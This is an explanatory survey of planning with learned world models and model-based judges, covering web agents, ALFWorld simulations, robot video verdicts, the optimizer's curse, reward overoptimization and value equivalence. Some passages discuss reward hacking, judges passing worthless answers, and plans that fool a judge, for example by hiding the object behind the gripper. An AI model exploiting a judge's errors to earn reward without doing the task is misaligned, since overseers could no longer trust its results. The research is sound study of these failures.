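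RAP solved 64% of problems in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, while ordinary step-by-step prompting solved almost none. RAP scored each predicted state partly by counting the goal conditions it met, so the goal wasn't a vague request that the model had to interpret.

Tree of Thoughts used a simpler search on the Game of 24, where the player must make 24 from four numbers. GPT-4 labelled each partial solution three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and the program kept the best five at each step. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24.

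*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023), known as LATS, applied Monte Carlo tree search to agents that act in an environment. The same language model chooses actions, scores states and writes feedback. LATS has no world model because it carries out its actions in the environment. A version that only reasoned, using GPT-3.5, answered 62% of HotpotQA test questions exactly right.

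Koh and colleagues' tree search likewise visited real pages, on resettable copies of websites. An agent on the live web can't place an order to test it and then undo it, so WebDreamer simulates instead. On the copied shopping site, WebDreamer took about 3 minutes per task, compared with 13 for tree search. Its overall success rate was somewhat lower, at 23.6% against 26.2%.

| System | Test | Success without the method (%) | Success with it (%) |
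|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Game of 24 | 4 | 74 |
| Koh and colleagues | VisualWebArena (copied websites) | 18.9 | 26.4 |
| Chae and colleagues | WebArena (copied websites) | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Gu and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 26.0 | 37.0 |

WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. In longer simulations, the model tended to invent a helpful next action that the predicted page didn't offer. All the candidate actions then seemed to lead towards success, so the scorer had little basis for ranking them.

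The absolute numbers in the table come from models of 2023 and 2024. More recent work finds that lookahead still helps, but within limits. *WebWorld* trained a simulator that helped an agent more than GPT-5 did on MiniWob, a set of small web tasks. More elaborate tree search added little, and the paper concludes that such simulators are more valuable for producing training data. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) lets an agent decide at each step whether to simulate an action or carry it out. According to Chen and Chen's summary of the result, agents rarely use even an accurate simulator well.

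Results are better where the model also learns from play. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025), a model with four billion parameters wrote down the rules of simple games as it played, and used words to predict the result of each move and assess positions. It reached success rates of 54% in Minesweeper, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 97% in the navigation game Frozen Lake. Training also changed the model's weights, so lookahead accounts for only part of these results.

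### Does the simulated state contribute anything?

Researchers usually test a simulator by removing it. When Gu and colleagues used the scorer to rate actions without their predicted outcomes, most of WebDreamer's advantage disappeared. But removing the simulator also removes text about each candidate action, and that text might help the scorer even if the prediction is wrong.

Chen and Chen's study, from November 2026, separates the two effects. It uses ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. They kept the planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer reads about each candidate. The test has 1,590 decisions with four candidate actions each, one of which can't be carried out. A conventional planning program that knows where every object is worked out the best action. The table shows how often three models chose it, in percent:

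| Note about each candidate | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Neutral filler of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| A simulation of another candidate | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true result, with success and failure swapped | 57.9 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| The true result | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The scorers do use the notes about outcomes, since true notes help and false ones hurt. But a model's own simulations help it no more than filler does. In one case, Llama-8B was already at a garbage can that held the CD it needed. Its simulation of "going to" that same garbage can described arriving and finding the CD. This raised the useless move's score from 6.82 to 7.47, above the score for picking up the CD. Replacing the simulation with the true result, "Nothing happens", lowered the move's score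 to 5.04.

Chen and Chen attribute the missing benefit mainly to how well the model predicts whether an action can be carried out. Llama-8B simulated 86% of the impossible actions as if they worked. The larger models made this mistake about a quarter of the time, but the impossible actions they identified were mostly ones their scorers had already ranked last. Simulations help when they contain information the scorer lacks. Notes written by Qwen-27B raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5.0 points but did not improve Gemma-31B's.

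Qwen-27B completed 109 of 134 tasks when it scored actions alone, 121 when it also saw its own simulations of their results, and 119 when it saw the true results. It completed 117 with a note that predicted nothing and only repeated what the agent had last seen at a place. When the model followed a simulation that placed the missing object somewhere new, the object was there only 32% of the time. Chen and Chen conclude that a simulation works mostly as a reminder, which saves the scorer from searching a long history for the relevant facts.

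The 117 and 121 successes come from a single run of each version, so the experiment can't show whether simulation is better than a reminder. Whether simulation appears to help also depends on the baseline. Simulations raised Gemma-31B's success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but the model had reached 77.6% by taking its first choice of action without any scoring.

### Learning what an outcome is worth

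If a model's simulations lack information, training on real outcomes might supply it. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, also from November 2026, train both the predictor and the scorer this way. The scorer is a critic, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to complete the task from a given state:

$$V(s) = P(\text{success} \mid s)$$

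For each candidate action $a$, the predictor generates the next observation. The program adds it to the agent's history to form a predicted state $\hat s(a)$, and the action's value is $V(\hat s(a))$. The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to this value. Opening a cabinet may reveal a long list of useless objects, while heating a mug may be what the task requires even though it produces only one short confirmation.

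In its first test, in ALFWorld, the critic chose among four proposed actions at each step. Taking the most common proposal led to success 56.9% of the time. Choosing the action whose predicted next state had the highest critic value led to 61.7% success with an untrained predictor and 66.4% with a trained one. The success rate was 70.4% when the critic scored the true next state instead of a prediction. The critic often misranked two actions with similar values, but in 12 pairs where one action always led to success and the other never did, it ranked 11 correctly.

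The full method, WM-PPO, uses these values to train the agent. (PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.) Training makes the agent more likely to propose the candidate with the highest value and less likely to propose the others. The average value of the candidates is an extra training target for the critic. To find out when to trust the values, the program returns to earlier points in some episodes, tries a different action and continues to the end. It then gives more weight to the kinds of comparison that predicted real outcomes well. After training, the agent acts without the predictor or the critic.

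With a similar number of real steps, WM-PPO raised success from 63.5% to 87.5% in ALFWorld and from 39.3% to 52.9% in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, but it used 2.7 to 3.8 times as many GPU-hours. One ScienceWorld task is to select a non-living thing and then move it into a box. The agent can select air, which is non-living, but cannot move it into the box. The critics scored selecting air at 0.03 to 0.34 and going to the hallway at 0.54 to 0.80. The agent succeeded in none of 24 attempts after selecting air and in 19 of 24 after going to the hallway.

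Gao and colleagues also trained a version that estimated each action's value directly, without predicting its result. The fair comparison is with WM-PPO without its extra critic target. The version that predicted results scored 88.4% against 84.4% in ALFWorld and 47.2% against 46.1% in ScienceWorld, but the direct version's scores varied between runs by more than these differences. So it is fairly clear that comparing candidates helps, but less clear how much the predicted text adds to final success.

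The critic also differs from WebDreamer's evaluator. It learned from a reward of 1 or 0 that the environment's programmers defined, so it estimates how likely this agent is to pass their check. It could not be trained this way for a new kind of request that has no check.

### What a prompted scorer gains and what it blurs

A prompted scorer needs no such check. It can score outcomes against any goal that someone can put into words, including conditions, prohibitions and vague wishes such as "a present that doesn't look expensive". Because it reads the whole predicted outcome together, it can score a plan that brings the padlock without its key as a failure, whereas a weighted sum of separate answers would give the plan half the credit. But it can judge only what the description mentions. If the simulator leaves out that the cheapest disk is second-hand, the score won't reflect that.

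In the planning rule at the start, the forecast $P(o \mid a)$ did not depend on the goal, which entered only through the score. Chae and colleagues' agent gives the user's request $I$ to both parts:

$$\hat o = \phi(o, a, I), \qquad \text{score}(a) = V(I, o, a, \hat o)$$

Here $o$ is the current page, $\phi$ the simulator and $\hat o$ its description of the next page. The same click on the same page can now have different forecasts for different users. This can be useful, because when the user cares about price, the simulator can include it in the description. But the simulator may also describe success because the user asked for it. Chen and Chen's simulators are also given the task, and Llama-8B often described what an action was meant to achieve. Chen and Chen did not test the same simulators without the task, so the cause could instead be that the model is weak. WebDreamer's simulation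 prompt leaves the request out, which is an easy way to keep the forecast separate from the goal.

The scoring model also does some of the forecasting, because it has to predict what will happen later to decide whether the agent is on the right track. WebDreamer's scoring prompt also includes a warning that the predicted changes may be unrealistic and an instruction to take this into account. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean that the task is half done, that the model lowered the score because the simulation might be unrealistic, or that its verdicts differed.

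Replacing the simulation with the true result, as Chen and Chen did, shows how much of the problem comes from wrong forecasts. It doesn't separate a misreading of the request from a bad judgment of the page, because the model interprets the request and judges the page in one answer. Suppose disk A costs €60 plus €15 for delivery, and disk B costs €70 with free delivery. If "cheapest" refers to the listed price, A is right, and if it includes delivery, B is right. If half of the model's 20 verdicts follow each reading, both disks score 0.5 and the planner treats them as equally good, although under either reading one is a success and the other a failure. The user could easily say which price they meant, but the agent can't tell from the tie that it should ask.

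## How far can a model's verdict be trusted once a planner searches against it?

A vision-language model can judge predicted video much as WebDreamer's scorer judged predicted web pages. Researchers measure its accuracy by testing it on recordings whose outcomes people have already labelled.

*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) uses a world model to generate video of a robot from its planned movements, then uses GPT-5 to judge from 32 frames and the task instruction whether the robot completed the task. Wu and Gao tested GPT-5 on 100 recordings of real robots, and it agreed with the human label on 78. It passed 33 of the 50 successes and 5 of the 50 failures, so most of its errors were missed successes.

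In a larger test, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (*RoboReward*, 2026) had 22 vision-language models, mostly from 2025, rate 2,831 robot recordings from 1 (no progress) to 5 (task complete). They compared the ratings with labels that a person had checked. GPT-5 was off by 0.81 points on average, though its error ranged from 0.21 to 1.37 depending on the collection the recordings came from. The lowest average error, 0.67, came from an eight-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for the task.

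No person would make some of these mistakes. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data, gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had missed the handle and left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had pulled the drawer open. When the task was to move a toy monkey onto a towel, it gave 5 to a robot that was still holding the monkey in the air. Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe these videos. It named the objects correctly, but reported that the gripper had closed around the handle and pulled, and that the monkey was lying on the towel. They suggest that when the frames don't show clearly what happened, the model fills in what usually happens in such a task.

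Judges can also report failures that aren't there. *RoboGaze* (2026) tests eight models on 914 generated robot videos, 210 of which contain no visible failure. When asked to reason step by step and list any failures, the models correctly reported none in only 17% of those 210 videos on average. So whether a judge is too strict or too lenient depends partly on what it is prompted to look for.

Models that judge text have similar weaknesses. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judge models often marked worthless answers as correct, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) compared 12 judges with expert reviews of 1,302 runs by web agents, and no judge did best on every benchmark.

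### What a pass is worth when most plans fail

Of the 38 recordings that GPT-5 passed in Wu and Gao's test, 33 (87%) were successes. But half of all the recordings were successes, and that share is usually much lower among a planner's candidates.

Suppose that 5% of candidate plans would succeed, and that the judge passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. The chance that a passed plan succeeds is

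$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.140} \approx 0.32.$$

The judge is right about 90% of all plans, but only a third of the plans it passes succeed, because there are 19 failures for every success. With GPT-5's pass rates from the recordings, 26% of the passed plans would succeed. Zhang and Li found that about 0.1% of first-round candidates on Push-T succeed. At that rate, even with the first judge, which is the better of the two, less than 1% of the passed plans would succeed.

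A planner that considers more plans is more likely to have a good one among them, but it still has to identify the good one. The next table assumes that the planner picks at random from the plans the judge passes, or from all the plans it considered if the judge passes none.

| Candidates | At least one would succeed | Chosen plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 32% |
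| 1,000 | 100% | 32% |

Searching ten candidates is much better than taking the first one. After about a hundred, further search doesn't help, because it adds good plans and false passes in the same proportion. Lowering the false-pass rate would help much more. For 90% of the judge's passes to be correct at this success rate, it could pass only about one in 200 of the plans that fail.

The calculation treats the judge's 10% false-pass rate as fixed, but the rate depends on which failures the judge is given. A robot arm waving in empty space is easier to recognise as a failure than a gripper that has stopped a few millimetres from the handle. A longer search produces more of these near misses, so the false-pass rate may be higher on the last candidates than on the first.

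### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge gives graded scores, each candidate's score can be written as its true value plus an error:

$$s_i = v_i + e_i$$

If the errors average zero, the score of a randomly chosen plan is correct on average. But the planner picks the plan with the highest score, and because each score is the plan's true value plus an error, that plan probably has both a high value and a large error in its favour. It therefore tends to turn out worse than its score, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

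When both parts follow independent bell curves centred on zero, with spreads $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_e$, the expected value of a plan with score $s$ is

$$E[v \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; s.$$

If the plans' true values and the judge's errors have equal spreads, half of the winning plan's score is error, on average. With both spreads set to 1, the best-scoring of 10 plans has an average score of 2.2 and a true value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, those averages are 4.6 and 2.3. Searching more plans widens the gap between the winner's score and its true value, but the true value also rises, so the search is worth doing.

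The outcome changes if the judge gives a few plans a high score whatever they achieve, as in the earlier example of the probe for the diamond. Suppose one plan in a thousand gets a score of 10 this way, perhaps because it hides the object behind the gripper, and such plans have an average true value of 0.

| Candidates | Chance that a fooling plan is among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
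|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.3 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.00 |

The score rises all the way down the table, while the true value rises and then falls back to that of a random plan. A test on a few hundred typical plans would probably include no plan that fools the judge, so it would not reveal the problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human preferences, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and then picked language-model answers by the smaller models' scores. As they optimized harder, the large model's score rose and then fell. For picking the best of $n$ answers, they fitted

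$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $R$ is the gain in the large model's score, $d$ measures how far the selection has moved from typical answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$. With 10 candidates $d$ is about 1.2, and with 10,000 it is about 2.9. A method that chooses among ten plans therefore puts little pressure on its judge, and its success says little about a search over thousands.

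### What happens with more candidates

*Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (Alzayer, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection in a simulated kitchen. A robot controller proposed up to ten sequences of movements for each scene. A video model generated a video of what each would look like, Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the videos, and the simulator showed whether the chosen sequence worked. On a range of tasks, success rose with the number of sequences proposed.

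This is good evidence that a judge can help choose among a few plans. But the curves end at ten candidates, all from a controller trained on demonstrations of the task. Such a controller rarely proposes the strange movements that a judge might score wrongly. CEM starts from random movements, so it might well find them.

Even an accurate judge cannot correct errors in the generated videos. When Alzayer and colleagues compared whole controllers, success rates in the videos closely tracked those in the simulator (a correlation of 0.98), but the videos showed success more often than the simulator did. For example, a door might swing shut in the video without the robot touching it. A judge that accurately reports what the video shows would then pass a plan that fails.

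When GPT-5 judged Wu and Gao's videos, the resulting success rates for seven controllers correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. A correlation like this can coexist with poor verdicts on individual videos, because mistakes about single videos partly cancel out in an average over 65 episodes. They don't cancel out when a planner picks the top-scored video and acts on it.

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) used a small vision-language model to score predicted progress towards the instruction on a real robot. The robot had to pick up and place objects its controller had not been trained on. It succeeded in 24% of 80 trials when it executed a single proposal from the controller. Choosing among five proposals raised this to 43%, and adding a few simple movements, such as "left" or "close the gripper", to the candidates raised it to 66%. In a test on only one object, increasing the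 number of proposals from three to five helped, but going to seven added little.

That plateau fits the first table, but one object is weak evidence, and the controller may simply have stopped generating new candidates. Cui and colleagues did find cases where their judge ranked worse candidates above better ones, often because different outcomes looked alike from the single camera.

### Training against a judge

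Reinforcement learning also searches against a judge. It tries many actions, makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and repeats this for thousands of steps, so it reinforces behaviour the judge passes by mistake just as it reinforces correct behaviour.

Lee and colleagues measured what this costs. They trained a real robot arm on two tasks three times each, with the reward coming from a person, from their own judge or from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. These are the success rates over 20 trials, in percent:

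| Source of the reward | Average rating error | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 5 | 10 |
| Person | – | 75 | 90 |
| Lee and colleagues' judge | 0.67 | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10 | 45 |

The two judges differ by only a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the robot learned to move the monkey half the time from one and learned almost nothing from the other. The robot also began at a 5% success rate, where false passes can easily outnumber correct ones. Accuracy on a fixed set still ranks judges well. The more accurate judge did better on both tasks, and in simulation Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a judge's accuracy and the success of the controller trained on it. But accuracy gives little idea of how much the remaining errors will reduce success.

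Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, replaced the robot with a predictor as well. Their controller acted inside a video world model for up to 40 steps, and GPT-4o watched the imagined video and returned pass or fail. The training compared eight attempts at the same task and favoured the actions from those that passed. The team then tested the controller on a real arm, usually in five rounds of ten trials per task. The table gives success rates in percent:

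| Task | Before | Imitating passed videos | Trained in a physics simulator | Trained on imagined video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40 | 30 | 34 | 58 |
| Close the drawer | 62 | 60 | 74 | 62 |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4 | 10 | 32 | 72 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8 | 17 | 40 | 78 |

A controller can improve greatly in the real world by training on one model's verdicts about another model's predictions. The gains on the eggplant tasks are far too large to be due to chance. The comparison with the physics simulator doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the simulator version used different scenes and a hand-written reward.

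Imitating the passed videos did much worse, although it used the same world model. Sharma and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that imitation may be more vulnerable to invented physics and wrong verdicts. They also trained versions with extra objects in the picture, new instructions or more tasks, which raised success from 74% to between 78% and 81%. They measured those gains inside the world model, where a controller that had learned to exploit the model's errors would also score well. They list hallucinated verdicts and reward hacking (earning reward without doing the task) as unsolved problems.

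### Rubrics, critics and abstention

A detailed rubric makes a judge considerably better. In their prompt, Alzayer and colleagues warn Gemini about objects that move before the gripper touches them, keep moving after it lets go, or jump to the goal between frames. Gemini must state what caused the result before giving its verdict, so that it cannot start from a final frame that looks right and invent a cause.

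*RoboGaze* measures the effect of such changes separately. Its system divides the instruction into subtasks and the video into short windows. Specialist prompts then look for particular kinds of failure, and a critic re-examines each reported failure and may reject it. One model plays all these roles. With Gemma4-31B, a model with open weights, the share of flawless videos cleared was as follows:

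| Version | Flawless videos cleared |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 11% |
| One call with the full rubric and context | 58% |
| Full system without the critic | 21% |
| Full system | 86% |

Human annotators reached 93% when compared with one another on a subset of the videos. The critic matters most here, but adding it reduced the share of severe failures the system found from 94% to 91%. For a planner, a missed failure can be worse than a false alarm, since search tends to pick the plans whose failures the judge misses.

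Asking the same judge nine times instead of once helped less, improving the accuracy of the reported failures by about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Repetition removes random variation but not mistakes that the model makes every time. In the example above, requiring two judges to pass a plan would raise the share of passes that were correct from 32% to 81% if the judges' errors were independent, but would not raise it at all if they made the same mistakes. Two prompts to one model probably fall between these cases, and two models trained on similar data may too.

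Lee and colleagues found that training on failures made their smaller judge much more accurate. Robot recordings mostly show successes, so the team created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not followed. Without these examples, the judge's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45. On recordings from one familiar type of robot, the error was about 0.8 either way, so a test on that robot alone would not have shown the difference.

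A judge can also give no verdict. Three of the 30 failure types in *RoboGaze* mean only that the frames don't show enough to decide. A planner could respond to such an answer by requesting another camera view or asking a person. It could also reject suspiciously high scores. In the example with fooling plans, rejecting every score above 6 would remove all of the fooling plans and almost no others, and the best of 1,000 would again have a true value of 2.3. Real fooling plans may be harder to separate by score, and setting the cutoff would require knowing how high a plan can score without fooling the judge.

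A trusted judge also improves the ranking when it selects what people or robots will use. *RoboGaze* rated six generated versions of each of 40 robot scenes and kept the half it rated higher. People who did not know the ratings judged 80% of those usable, compared with 71% for a competing system with the same rubric and 65% for a model trained to give videos overall scores.

### Checking in the real environment

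The judge's mistakes matter less if the agent can find out whether a plan worked and try another if it didn't. In the example, a robot that tries the plans the judge passes, one after another, needs about three attempts on average to find one that succeeds, compared with 20 if it tries plans at random. So the judge is still very useful here, even though about two thirds of the plans it passes fail.

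Real attempts can also correct the predictor. Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 real runs for each of their four tasks, retrained the world model on them, and trained the controller again. Its success at closing the drawer rose from 62% to 95%. Training the original controller further from a single picture of the real scene, without any real runs, raised its success on that task from 62% to 100% but generally made it worse at the others.

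These checks need some way to recognize success in the real environment. A sensor can detect whether a drawer is open, but the cleaning robot's camera can't see dirt under the rug. Trying plans in turn also requires that a failed attempt do little harm. A robot can safely pull at a drawer three times, but if the second plan on its list breaks the vase, it is too late to correct the judge's mistake.

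## Is a predictor neutral between goals if someone chose what it forecasts?

A predictor with no objective of its own can still suit some goals better than others, because its designers chose what it forecasts. A predictor that can help a drone deliver either a pizza or a bomb would be little help with counting pigeons, because its designers had no reason to make it forecast pigeons.

Predictors of raw observations, such as video generators, are the least tied to particular goals. Anything the camera records can affect the training error, so training can lead the model to represent it. But someone still chose where to point the camera and how to measure the error. If every pixel counts equally, a large curtain contributes more to the error than a small key does.

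Other predictors keep only what their designers consider relevant. Fu and colleagues compress image features into a smaller latent that they call "task-centric". Their definition doesn't mention a task. It requires the latent to contain what is needed to predict the robot's own body, such as its joint positions and gripper. That suits many movement tasks, but a latent could meet the definition and omit the colour of the walls, which a robot looking for the blue room would need. (Their training also rewards reconstructing the image features, which preserves some of this information.)

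*World Models with Configurable Perception* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a written query to select what the latent records. When several T-shaped blocks are in view, changing the colour named in the query changes which block is recorded. In tests on three simulated tasks with up to eight moving lookalikes, planning succeeded 67.8% of the time with the right query and 31.6% with a query that named another object, barely more than with random actions (29.1%). The goal image and the planner were the same in both cases, so in this design the goal is specified through the predictor as well as the score.

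MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is at the far end of the range. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained its model to predict only the next reward, the total reward to expect later (the value), and the moves its own search would choose (the policy). Its hidden state does not have to match the board. Without being given the rules, it played Go, chess and shogi as well as AlphaZero, an earlier system that was given them.

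Suppose someone wants to use the chess model to capture as many pawns as possible, regardless of who wins. The model doesn't forecast anything about pawns, so the planner has no pawn count to maximize. A probe might find the pawns in the hidden state, since they affect who wins, but training doesn't create the same incentive to encode scenery that never affects the score in an Atari game.

A planner could also try to lose by choosing the moves with the lowest forecast value. But *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's forecasts of reward become less accurate as behaviour departs from the behaviour that produced its training data. An agent trying to lose would probably behave very differently from that, which would make its forecasts less accurate.

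### When two models count as the same

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what a model like MuZero's has to get right. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and let $v$ be a function that gives each state a number. A model with reward $r$ and transition probabilities $p$ can look one step ahead from state $s$ and compute

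$$E_{a \sim \pi,\; s' \sim p}\big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s')\,\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later reward. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if this number is the same in both models for every state, policy and function in the set.

Suppose a robot sweeps a dirty floor. In truth, the dirt ends up under the rug with probability 0.99 and otherwise stays where it was. A simpler model has no rug and forecasts a clean floor with probability 0.99. Leave out the reward and the discount, and compare two functions:

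| Function | True model | Simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if the floor looks clean, otherwise 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 if there is no dirt in the room, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

The two models are equivalent for the first function alone, and a designer could reasonably choose the simpler one, but adding the second function rules that model out.

Adding policies or functions can only rule out more models, and with enough of both, only a perfect model is left. Designers don't have to list every function, because a model that passes for some functions also passes for every weighted sum of them.

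Requiring a model to be accurate for more policies does not by itself make it accurate for other goals. In *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), the model must give the correct long-run value of every policy under a single reward. Many different models can meet this requirement. If the reward never depends on the background of an image, for example, a model may forecast any background. The best policy in such a model is also the best in the real environment, but only for that reward. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimizes an upper limit on the error in policy values. More varied play would therefore improve MuZero's model for its own game without making it suitable for a different objective.

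### Better forecasts and worse plans

A designer who avoids the limits of specialized models by making a general model as accurate as possible may still not get better plans. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) explains why. Engineers train a predictor to give high probability to what happens next, then use it to earn reward, and better predictions don't guarantee more reward.

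Researchers took a model that balanced a pole on a moving cart with a reward of 176. They then searched for changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood the model assigned to held-out data. The reward fell to 98, while the forecasts improved slightly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it shows that reward can fall without the forecasts getting worse, but not how often that happens.

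In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) continued ordinary training from published LeWorldModel weights and measured the effect on prediction error and planning success. On Push-T, one more pass through the data cut the one-step error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Four further passes cut the remaining error by 11%, but success rose by only 0.2 points, too little for their test to detect. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 93%, while success fell by 0.7 points. One probable reason is that the planner's cost function is plain latent distance, which often fails in TwoRoom even with exact forecasts.

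Another possible reason is that the remaining errors concern things the plan doesn't depend on. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026), which Chen and Chen cite, reports that the total error of learned world models correlates only weakly with planning quality, while error on decision-relevant variables correlates strongly. The result comes from a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal.

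Wang, Fan and Huang took a perfect simulator whose state is described by twelve numbers, and added noise to the numbers they chose. Six of the numbers matter to the task, such as the position of the key. The other six, which include a colour and the positions of two wandering objects, don't. A model with noise only on the irrelevant numbers led to success 97% of the time, compared with 37% for a model that had nearly the same total error but most of its noise on the relevant numbers. Over 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error on the relevant numbers.

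Their second experiment, the most relevant to neutrality, changed the task so that the colour showed which of two goals was safe and which was a hazard. A model with a noisy colour forecast, which had succeeded 97% of the time on the first task, dropped to 82%. A model with a similar amount of noise in its forecast of a blinking light stayed at 97%. Neither model had changed, so the goal alone determined which errors did harm.

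But the correlations are weaker evidence about learned models than Chen and Chen's sentence suggests. Of the 55 models, 48 were the true simulator with added noise, and the planner never read the six irrelevant numbers. Among the seven learned models, neither measure reliably ranked them by planning success. The learned model trained without the irrelevant numbers had the lowest decision-relevant error of the seven, but planning with it succeeded only 4% of the time because its rollouts drifted away from its training data. Estimating from data which numbers matter also failed. So even a designer who knows the task can't safely delete everything it doesn't need from the predictor.

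### Forecasting features for a family of goals

A designer can also aim between one goal and all goals. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a fixed list of features $\phi$, such as the food and water an animal gets at each step. A goal is a list of weights $w$, and the reward is the weighted sum $r = \phi \cdot w$. For each policy, the agent learns its successor features,

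$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = E\big[\phi_1 + \gamma \phi_2 + \gamma^2 \phi_3 + \dots\big],$$

which are the discounted totals of food and water it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The value of the policy is then $\psi^{\pi} \cdot w$. When the animal becomes thirsty, only the weights change, and a single multiplication gives the new value of every stored policy. The agent takes the action that looks best under any of them. If the stored values are exact, it does at least as well as each of the old policies.

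Now suppose a heating controller has temperature as its only feature, and the owner wants the room at 20 degrees:

| Policy | Average temperature | Average of the squared temperature | Share of time at 20 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the room at 20 | 20 | 400 | 100% |
| Spend half the time at 15 and half at 25 | 20 | 425 | 0% |

No weight on temperature can distinguish the two policies, because a weight can only favour a warmer or a colder room. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that when a reward can't be written as a weighted sum of the features, the usual remedy is to use the closest weighted sum. If the data contain 15, 20 and 25 degrees equally often, the best-fitting straight line through the wanted rewards (0, 1 and 0) is flat, so the controller becomes indifferent to temperature. Adding the squared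 temperature as a feature solves the problem, but the designer has to think of it before training.

A planner that forecasts the temperature at each step doesn't have this limit, because it can apply any formula to each forecast before adding up the results. Successor features add up the temperatures first, which makes changing goals very fast but loses information about individual steps.

Newer methods learn the features instead of having someone list them. The forward-backward method learns features and their expected totals together from data without rewards. According to *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it handles a new reward by linear regression on the learned features, so the features may still be unable to express some rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*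 (2026) extends the method to goals that aren't sums of rewards, such as dividing time evenly between two rooms. In theory the extended method can recover every policy, including random ones, but that would take infinitely many features, and in practice it recovers fewer policies. Other methods train on many made-up rewards. Di Ventura and colleagues note that the success of these methods depends on how well the designer's chosen rewards cover later tasks.

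### Who decides which errors are acceptable?

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar choice. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never fully proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

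Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that the same risk arises earlier, when scientists choose methods and describe their data. Her main case is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours could lead to unnecessary regulation, while leaving them out could endanger public health. People who label training data for a predictor face similar choices, for instance when a blurry frame might show a broken vase.

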